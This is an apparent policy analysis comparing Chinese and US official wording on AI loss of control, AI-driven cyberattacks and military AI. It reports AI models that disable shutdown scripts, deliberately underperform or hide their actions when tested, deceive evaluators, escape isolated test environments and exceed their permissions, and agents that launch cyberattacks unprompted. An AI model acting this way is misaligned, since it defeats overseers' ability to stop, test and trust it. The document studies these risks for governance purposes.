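The second use concerns agents that act outside their instructions. In Framework 3.0, TC260 names "loss of control over agents' behaviour" (智能体行为失控) as a prominent risk. The CAC had already issued joint guidelines on agents in May 2026. These list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper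 behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Most events such guidelines address would be deviations.

The third and gravest use is in Framework 2.0, which includes a principle against *shikong* risks that threaten human survival and development. This corresponds to Apollo's strict degree. Elsewhere, TC260 describes this danger with a different phrase, *tuoli renlei kongzhi* (脱离人类控制), or "breaking away from human control". The English version of 2.0 translates that phrase as "loss of human control" and uses "loss of control" for the entry on weapons knowledge. An English reader could easily mistake the two entries for variants of one risk.

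Searching for the Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, can also mislead. The most detailed passage on disobedient models in Framework 3.0, item 2.1.1(d), is titled "behaviour departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期), and neither the item nor the box beneath it uses the word. The search would find the malfunctioning warehouse robot but miss the model that disables its own shutdown script.

Experts from the two countries have noticed the difficulty. Their discussions cover the clarification of terms as well as loss of control itself, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

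### Whose control?

Some Western analysts think Chinese officials also have the Communist Party's own control in mind. Sheehan and Singer read Framework 2.0 as reflecting a fear that AI could escape human control and therefore the Party's control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a July 2026 collection of expert comments, that "controllability" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

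Arcesati was commenting on Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, which contained his first known use of *shikong* for AI. She thought he probably meant systems that misbehave. But she found it unclear whether China's leaders worry the way foreign safety researchers do about alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend.

Suppose a chatbot helps a dissident write a banned pamphlet. It is following a person's instructions, so it is under human control, but not under the Party's control. Li's definition doesn't settle whether this counts as *shikong*, because it refers to human intentions without specifying which humans. The House discussion draft of June 2026 is clearer because it refers to a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

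The political reading plausibly explains why Beijing cares about control. It explains much less about TC260's item 2.1.1(d), which concerns models that take permissions, deceive testers and refuse instructions. None of these behaviors is specific to one-party rule, and a model that refused to shut down would alarm an American company just as much.

People could also lose control slowly, by letting machines exercise judgement for them. Arcesati cites an essay, published in the Party's theory journal the day before Xi's speech, that seems to favour a broad idea of human control covering human judgement and power. Framework 2.0 warned that reliance on AI could erode people's capacity for independent learning and research. NIST's generative AI profile covers excessive trust in a system under "human-AI configuration". The two governments therefore share part of this worry without calling it loss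 of control. Stix and her colleagues left the disempowerment of humanity out of their scale because they considered it too uncertain.

### From a future danger to reported behaviour

The Chinese wording has become more concrete with each edition. In Framework 1.0, TC260 said it could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Framework 2.0 kept this sequence and added a cause, a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. An expert interpretation on the CAC's website, which The Straits Times also describes, referred to a scenario of "AI breaking loose".

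Framework 2.0 also proposed more remedies. The first item in its new appendix on trustworthy AI calls for a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". TC260 paired its circuit breakers with "one-click control". Both are useful only if the operator's switch still works, which is doubtful for anything worse than a deviation.

Framework 2.0 also includes regular testing by developers for potential loss of control. In the English text quoted by Tsinghua CISS, developers "will be required" to do this, but the Chinese sentence says only that they test regularly. The Framework is voluntary in both languages, so an American negotiator who relied on the translation would overestimate developers' obligations.

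The references to AI self-awareness were a weak point in the first two editions because many Chinese experts do not believe in it. In a Party magazine article, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), Yang Jianlei calls AI a production tool with no consciousness and describes the fear that machines will replace people as a panic caused by ignorance of the technology. A reader who agreed with Yang could dismiss the whole entry in 2.0 as science fiction.

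Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, agrees that nobody has evidence of conscious AI but argues that the danger does not depend on it. In a November 2026 talk, reported in 光明网's *如何给智能体划边界？院士谈人工智能衍生安全风险*, he said that an agent that can plan and gives its goal more weight than its constraints will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get around it. He blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for results. If a forbidden shortcut earns the reward, training can make the model more likely to take it again.

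Item 2.1.1(d) of Framework 3.0 fits Fang's argument well because it describes behaviour and does not mention awareness. TC260 warns that a model may break rules to complete a task, acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass its safeguards. It also warns that the model may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

The box beneath the item summarises what the industry has reported about a few models. Some altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to stop. Others recognised that they were being tested and, to get a better assessment, deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores. According to the box, such behaviour makes it harder to control or interrupt AI and to trust the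 results of safety tests.

These are second-hand reports, and the box does not name the companies or the models. They show that Chinese officials consider such incidents credible, but they don't establish what Chinese laboratories have found. They still weaken the idea that loss of control is only an American concern. So does a report in The Straits Times that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the limits of a British test environment in August 2026.

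Principle 1.5 changed less obviously, and its title still combines trustworthy applications with preventing *shikong*. In 2.0 the principle referred to threats to human survival, while in 3.0 it refers to agents' behaviour and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It now gives priority to the kind of failure that companies already see, although principle 1.1 calls for timely measures against risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展).

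The sentence in principle 1.5 about laws and monitoring appears word for word in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a July commentary by Zhong Yan on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. It also closely resembles what Xi called for in Shanghai that month. TC260 probably took it from Xi's speech, so the principle has political weight but is little evidence of the drafters' technical thinking. Zhong's commentary applies *shikong* to an American AI agent that exceeded the limits of a test, and presents the incident as an example of what lax American policy can lead to.

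### The American wording

The loss-of-control clause in Biden's 2023 order is much narrower than *shikong* because it required deception or obfuscation. It would not cover a robot that crashes or an agent that openly ignores its instructions. The order also applied only to models that posed a serious risk, which would exclude most deviations.

NIST's 2023 framework recommends an off switch, which would deal with many deviations, and the AI Action Plan supports research on control and interpretability. But unlike TC260's box, neither these documents nor NIST's later guidance describes a model that resists shutdown.

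CAISI's mandate allows it to test for such a model but does not mention the danger explicitly. The most detailed recent American wording on loss of control comes from Congress.

The broadest definition is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in 2025. It would have the Department of Energy assess how likely loss of control is. Stix and colleagues quote its definition, which includes an AI system that

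- behaves contrary to its instructions or deviates from its operators' rules
- alters its safety constraints without authorisation, or operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals its designers did not intend
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

The reference to harming humanity seems to apply only to the last item. If so, a chatbot that ignored an instruction to answer in French would count as a loss of control. This is very close to Li's definition of *shikong*, which also combines a failure to follow human intentions with a failure of oversight. Such breadth is therefore not unique to the Chinese term, since two senators defined loss of control about as broadly in English.

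The House texts of 2026 define loss of control more narrowly than the Senate bill, because their thresholds for casualties and damage would exclude minor deviations. A single disobedient agent could count as loss of control under the Senate bill but not under either House text. Congress has not chosen between these definitions, so there is no single US definition that China's could match.

### Three test cases

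The table applies the test for a shared category (same harm, same actor, same feature of the AI system) to three forms of lost control. "Named" and "implied" mean the same as in the earlier tables.

| Case | Framework 3.0 | AI Action Plan and NIST guidance | Other US texts, none in force | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its permissions | Named | Implied | Named in the Senate bill | Mostly verbal |
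| A model deceives its testers | Named | Implied | Biden's order and the FRONTIER Act name deception of overseers | Real |
| AI automates AI research | Named in the preface | Absent | NSM-25 asked for tests of a related ability | Partial |

**An agent exceeds its permissions.** Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer records, and the agent deletes a database it had no authority to touch. Framework 3.0 could cover this in two places. If an administrator mistakenly gave the agent too much access, the case belongs under TC260's entry on agents' identities and permissions (2.2.1(a)). If the model obtained the access itself, the case belongs under item 2.1.1(d). The distinction is useful because better password management would solve the first problem but might not stop a model that looks for ways around it.

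Under the Senate bill, the second version would count as loss of control, and perhaps the first would too, since the agent went beyond its intended scope. Biden's order would have covered neither unless the model evaded oversight through deception, and the House texts would require a threat of far greater harm. Both countries have official texts in which an agent like this is "out of control", but the American text is a bill that hasn't passed, and the event described is usually a deviation rather than a catastrophe. Negotiators could therefore agree on the phrase quickly without agreeing about catastrophe.

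Apollo Research recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs for a task. This is also sensible advice for the CAC's guidelines and would be a good subject for shared technical standards. Excessive permissions would be a poor reason to stop training frontier models, because companies could fix most cases by changing the agent's access.

**A model deceives its testers.** Here the documents agree on the basic problem, a model that deceives the people responsible for it about what it is doing or can do. Biden's order named deception as a means of evading oversight, and Framework 3.0 names deceiving evaluators and hiding abilities. The FRONTIER Act covers deception that undermines a developer's controls.

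The two texts differ more in how they describe the harm. TC260 worries that safety constraints will fail and test results will become unreliable, but doesn't say how much damage must follow. The FRONTIER Act counts only deception that materially increases catastrophic risk, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. If a model deliberately failed an ordinary test of its knowledge of viruses, item 2.1.1(d) of the Chinese text would clearly apply. The American bill could apply too, because the test wasn't designed to provoke deception, but only if the hidden knowledge materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the Chinese text would cover a model that lied in a staged exercise with a fake shutdown order.

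This is still the strongest overlap on loss of control. The difference over staged exercises is technical, and testers from both countries could discuss it without first agreeing on what *shikong* means. The overlap's weakness is that Trump revoked the US order that named the danger, and Congress has not passed the bill that would name it again.

If a model can do the work of AI researchers, the next model may arrive sooner and be better at research, and so on. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The worry is that people would have less and less time to test each model before it helped build the next.

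TC260 raises this worry in the preface to Framework 3.0, writing that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend" of recursive improvement (自我递归提升). The comparable warnings in versions 1.0 and 2.0 began with future possibilities that TC260 could not rule out. In the 3.0 preface, TC260 asks only for attention and vigilance and imposes no duties.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many in the West underestimate how far China has come in self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it (cited in Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

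A more prominent Chinese warning followed on 16 November 2026 in the *Qiushi* article *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). Its writer, Qing Yuan, says there are signs of frontier models escaping human constraints. Qing adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative.

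According to the same post, however, some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and the article may express the journal's view rather than a change in policy. A shorter piece on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), proposes uncrossable red lines, early warning and emergency response, but doesn't define the lines or call for slower development. It suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would leave a joint rule on self-improving AI until much later.

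Fang's proposal is more specific. He would let AI improve itself but not approve its own evolution, and let it use tools but not widen its own permissions. A government could turn the first principle into a rule that a person must approve each new version before it replaces the old one. But Fang spoke at an academic conference, and his principles have no official standing. The rule would also be easy to satisfy on paper if the person approving the new version had no time to examine what the AI had changed.

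NSM-25 included a test for models that automate the development of other dangerous models. The test was narrower than TC260's concern because it covered specific abilities, not the pace of progress as a whole. But a laboratory could at least attempt it, which made the memorandum more practical on this subject than any text China has now. Trump has since replaced the memorandum, and the FRONTIER Act omits the June draft's rule on internal use, where automated AI research takes place.

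Leading Chinese companies openly pursue the AI self-improvement that Chinese officials warn about. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". None of the official texts from either country gives a figure for how much of a laboratory's research AI may do before people must step in.

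## Do both governments treat AI cyberattacks as the same danger?

Both governments see the same danger in AI cyberattacks by criminals. Officials in both countries worry that AI will let unskilled people carry out serious attacks. Each government also fears attacks by foreign states, although China's Framework 3.0 only implies this. Framework 3.0 has a separate entry for attacks that an AI agent starts without orders, but President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models does not mention them.

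### Three dangers with one name

"AI cyberattack" can mean at least three things. A criminal gang or terrorist group could use a capable model to break into a hospital's computers. A rival state could use one to shut down an electricity grid. An AI agent could break into a system because that helped it finish an ordinary task.

An attack of the last kind has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

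Public warnings often don't distinguish between these dangers. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a June 2026 statement from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States, about "malicious actors", which could mean a ransomware gang or a foreign intelligence service. GCSP lists cyber escalation among the risks the major powers agree on, and cites hostile states' use of frontier models to automate attacks. That is odd evidence of agreement, since the US and China regularly accuse each other of hacking.

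### American wording before 2026

Unlike the clause on weapons, the clause on automated cyberattacks in Biden's 2023 order did not name an attacker, so it could have applied to a model useful to criminals, a foreign state or no particular group. The order's proposed reporting rules for cloud providers were more specific because they concerned foreign customers.

The AI Action Plan's warning about foreign adversaries' models points to the danger from a rival state. Neither document sets a level at which a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous. Trump's 2026 order directs officials to set one in secret.

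### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives.

Much of the order, as published on the White House website, is about defence. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military, classified and civilian networks. He told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Officials also had to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The order therefore treats frontier models as both a threat and a defence.

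Biden's order used a computing threshold, while this one uses a cyber capability threshold, which officials set through a classified benchmarking process. A model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, makes the decision after consulting other officials. Because only cyber ability counts, a small model that was very good at hacking could qualify, while a much larger one that could help someone grow a virus might not.

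The voluntary part has three steps:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government then choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. But the order does not require a developer to delay anything if officials find an alarming ability during that time. Trump also specified that this section gives no authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models, so officials could not use it to stop a training run.

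Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment and the agency may not tell them the result. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that a company can't see or contest the benchmark that determines its model's status. His objection is strongest for models already on the market, because the NSA would presumably need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one.

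The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This deals directly with criminals but would do little about an incident like the Hugging Face hack, where apparently nobody meant to break in.

### How Washington has carried out the order

The White House introduced its classified review in August. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the review gives the government no general power to block a release, but that officials can put pressure on developers in other ways, such as through their control of federal contracts, research funding and export licences. A company that wants to sell to the government may have little choice but to take part.

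At the start of September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company still planned a broad release but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This resembles the staged release in Trump's order, though OpenAI set the threshold itself.

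The administration may be much stricter in private than the text of the order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or explain what legal power officials used.

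GCSP calls the order a template that other governments can adapt. China could copy it by having a Chinese security agency test Chinese models against a secret benchmark of its own. But neither government could then tell whether the other's threshold was stricter, or whether the other was applying it at all.

### Section 2.2.3 of Framework 3.0

TC260 gives cyberattacks more prominence in Framework 3.0 than in the first edition. In the preface, it says AI-assisted attacks have become much more automated, larger in scale and more intelligent, and that this is reshaping the contest between attackers and defenders. It also warns that risks are spreading from computer networks into the physical world.

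Section 2.2.3 has three entries on AI's impact on cybersecurity. Item (a) covers the spread of attack skills (网络攻击能力扩散). TC260 says that someone who can describe an attack in ordinary language may now be able to carry out a complex one. It adds that attackers could build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on, and that AI makes attacks larger, longer-lasting and harder to notice.

Item (b) is about defences that fall behind (网络防御能力滞后). Many security systems rely on fixed rules or samples of known attacks, and an AI system that keeps changing its approach may never match those rules or samples. TC260 describes this as a risk of structural failure, meaning that adding more rules would not be enough.

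The same item contains the section's only hint of rivalry between states. TC260 writes that uneven AI development is upsetting the balance of security capability in cyberspace, but doesn't specify whose capabilities it means. It could mean those of small companies and poor countries, or China's if American laboratories kept the best models to themselves.

Item (c) covers agents that attack on their own (自主化网络攻击威胁). TC260 describes an agent with a legitimate goal that oversteps its rules, forms its own intention to attack and carries out the attack. No criminal is involved, and the person who set the task may not know about the attack.

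According to a box beneath the entry, this could happen because companies give agents permission to use networks, run programs and change files. If the limits on the model, the isolation of its environment and the monitoring are all inadequate, bad reasoning can lead directly to real actions. TC260 adds that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and got past the limits of their test environments.

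### Which danger each text addresses

"Named" and "implied" mean the same as in the earlier tables. The last column covers attacks that an AI system starts by itself.

| Text | Criminals or terrorists | Rival state | No person ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Implied | Named | Absent |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Named | Implied | Absent |
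| Framework 1.0 (2024) | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Named | Implied | Named |

The two current texts agree most clearly about the danger from criminals. Scientists from both countries share this worry. At a meeting in London in April 2026, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and others warned that non-state groups with limited technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They called on governments to cooperate on prevention. A test for this danger could resemble a trial of biological uplift, with volunteers who have no hacking experience attacking a practice network.

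The order's benchmark measures what a model can do, so it is a poor test of whether a model will attack without being told to. A weaker model might do so more often than a highly capable one. To test for this, testers would have to give agents harmless tasks and watch whether they broke the rules to finish them. The American wording closest to describing such attacks is in the June 2026 House draft, which covers attacks without meaningful human oversight. That would also include an attack that a criminal started and left running.

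Both governments fear foreign attack, but each fears it from the other. In *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks* (2021), the Chinese experts Fang, Shi and colleagues warned of autonomous attacks that would adapt and cooperate. They advised China to build matching capabilities and quickly bring AI tools for attack and defence into practical use, though this advice was not government policy. Fang Binxing, the lead author, now argues that agents should not be able to widen their own permissions. That position is compatible with his earlier advice, because a government can want agents that attack on command and still want strict limits on agents that attack by themselves.

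### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

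The companies told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks.

Anthropic had been much more open earlier in the year. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail, neither of which affected systems in use. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards that independent cryptographers considered impractical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Anthropic was probably more secretive about the December findings because they concern cryptography that people rely on now.

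The US government responded on 2 December, three days before the companies' statement. The NSA, the White House cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA jointly said that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Their joint statement calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, Trump's preferred name for the technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It names cybercriminals, nation-states and adversaries as threats, but does not mention AI systems that attack on their own.

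On the same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The two messages are consistent, because a weakness can matter long before anyone can use it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

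The government had gone further in private. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing faster than expected on the relevant mathematics, according to VandeHei. The administration asked them to pause. All three did, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had slowed almost to a stop in November.

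Reuters also reported that the NSA is considering security clearances for people who do such research and a requirement that the agency see important findings first. It is unclear whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should decide how this work proceeds and who sees the results. But the companies' joint statement endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

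Both governments have reason to fear discoveries like these and to want them. Whoever learns of a weakness first can repair its own systems, and may also be able to read other people's messages. The NSA does both kinds of work. Its public advice suggests that the agency's fear was stronger than its interest in spying this time, because a general move to new encryption would eventually make the weaknesses useless to American spies too. However, the move will take years, and seeing future findings first would give the agency an advantage in the meantime.

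To the Chinese government, the episode would look like the imbalance TC260 described in item (b). American companies know of weaknesses in encryption that is probably also used in China, and the US government is the only one they say they told. According to VandeHei, American intelligence officials worry instead that China could steal the work and use it. If a joint rule required each country to report such discoveries to the other, both would have to give up an intelligence advantage.

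The pause is also a recent example of American laboratories stopping work because a government thought it dangerous. It covered one line of research and did not stop the training of frontier models. Anthropic released new models in November while its cryptography work was on hold. Beijing could not have verified the pause. The public learned of the pauses at Google and Anthropic from anonymous sources, and VandeHei was not sure that every company had complied.

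## What do the two governments say about military AI?

Both governments say that military AI could cause accidents or push a crisis into war. In November 2024, their presidents agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But each government also fears the other's military advantage, and in January 2026 the Pentagon said that falling behind was the greater danger.

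### What the civilian documents leave out

The civilian lists of AI risks mostly leave out military AI. President Biden left it to NSM-25, NIST's guidance on generative AI omits it, and the House discussion draft of June 2026 exempts most of it. President Trump kept this division when he replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He asked for a separate policy on AI in national security systems, which should match the civilian rules only "to the extent appropriate".

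TC260's Framework treats weapons as something that terrorists or other outsiders might build with a model's help. Accounts of its three editions mention no entry on how China's own armed forces use AI, probably because TC260 works under the CAC, which has no authority over the People's Liberation Army. The army answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

Most of the American and Chinese lists do not mention military systems, whereas the European Union's AI Act explicitly excludes them. American and Chinese officials express their fears about military AI in defence and arms control texts instead, so its absence from the lists is poor evidence that they think it is safe.

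### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). One of its purposes is to make failures less likely and less harmful, so it is largely about accidents. It binds the department, but a defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements:

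- **Human in the loop:** a person selects the target or group of targets, and the weapon engages only those.
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon selects targets while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the weapon selects and engages targets by itself.

The Pentagon allows all three. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they can do this before the weapon is launched. For example, a commander might study a stretch of sea, conclude that only enemy warships are there and release a drone that picks its own target. Under the Congressional Research Service's reading of the rule, the decision to release the drone can count as human judgment even though nobody approves the final strike.

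Officials don't always describe the policy this way. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That would be a much stricter rule than the one in the directive's text. A Chinese negotiator who relied on the official's statement would think the United States had already given up weapons it still permits.

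The directive also focuses on weapons, but much military AI helps people decide what to attack. An ordinary missile that a pilot fires at a building is not an autonomous weapon, even if software put the building on the target list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should include such software. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

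The war with Iran made this gap more pressing. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. US forces also struck a girls' school by mistake, reportedly because their data was out of date. The report does not establish that AI chose the school, but this kind of error could pass through a targeting system even if engineers had tested the missile carefully.

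In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The deadline passed in early September 2026, apparently without a public announcement of a new version. The 2023 text is the latest on public record, but it is unclear whether it is still in force. The law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, so members of Congress may know more than the public.

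The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put parts of the directive into law. Its June draft of the 2027 defence bill would require that operators have a way to intervene or shut a system down, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require a register of failures and near misses. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the same technologies.

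### From prohibited uses to "any lawful use"

The Biden administration tried to limit military AI abroad and at home. Abroad, the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Camp and Bachman count 55 countries that endorsed its principles on international law, accountability and human oversight. China was not one of them. The declaration is not binding, and NSPM-11 does not withdraw American support for it.

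The Biden administration published a framework alongside NSM-25 that listed prohibited uses of AI. US agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. The framework also forbade removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

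In June 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", a phrase that would cover this list. Some of the banned conduct remains illegal under other laws, and NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance. The public text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the nuclear rule, but the classified annex it provides for could contain one.

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to keep their global lead, while making sure that it was secure and reliable. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned this into a strategy for his department, which now also uses the name Department of War. The strategy describes military AI as a race and calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute.

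Hegseth wrote in the strategy that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", though he did not deny that a badly aligned system could do harm.

Hegseth also ordered that new AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier systems were not yet reliable enough for such weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth moved to have it labelled a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute appears to have been about future uses.

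NSPM-11 settled the principle in the government's favour by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system on which American forces depend. Trump also required military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. The policy therefore still addresses the risk of accidents, mostly through engineering requirements.

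The Pentagon may not be meeting its own standards. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials on ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Four said the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the department's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment. The office that teaches these guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but neither fact easily explains the unfilled posts.

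Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets October 2027 as the target for the command's initial capability. The command's mission includes quickly building large numbers of cheap unmanned systems.

### China's position papers

China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so the evidence of its position comes mostly from diplomatic statements. The fullest is the *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which says that weapons must remain under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. It also asks countries not to use immature technology that could have serious consequences, and warns of miscalculation and escalating conflicts.

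The same paper asks major countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It also calls for self-restraint in AI research and development, which is closer to a limit on building systems than anything in most official texts from either government. But it sets no condition for when the restraint should begin, and it defends every country's right to technological progress. The paper appeals to other governments and creates no rule for the Chinese army.

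The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 repeats the call for prudence in one sentence but does not name any weapon or practice that the call would rule out.

The white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025) carries more weight because it comes from China's State Council Information Office. It warns that military uses of AI, cyberspace and outer space are changing the balance between attack and defence and threatening strategic stability. It also accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority". The white paper states current policy, but nobody could enforce it against the Chinese military.

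The white paper also says that China never takes part in an arms race. This is hard to reconcile with Xi's report to the 2022 Party congress, which called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. Both documents are official, but the white paper is meant to show foreigners how China wants military AI to look, whereas the congress report directed the army on what to build.

### The weapons China would ban

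China says it supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but its definition is very narrow. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks on conventional weapons in Geneva, Chinese diplomats separated "acceptable" from "unacceptable" systems. An unacceptable system has at least these five features:

- it is lethal
- it operates without human intervention or control throughout its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
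- it kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect

A weapon must have all five to count as "unacceptable", so almost nothing would qualify. A swarm of drones that hunted soldiers without supervision would escape the ban if it had a working off switch. A machine that could not be recalled would also escape the ban if it always distinguished soldiers from civilians, though it would not count as "acceptable" either, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable system at any time. Armies have little use for a weapon that they can't stop and that may attack their own troops, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

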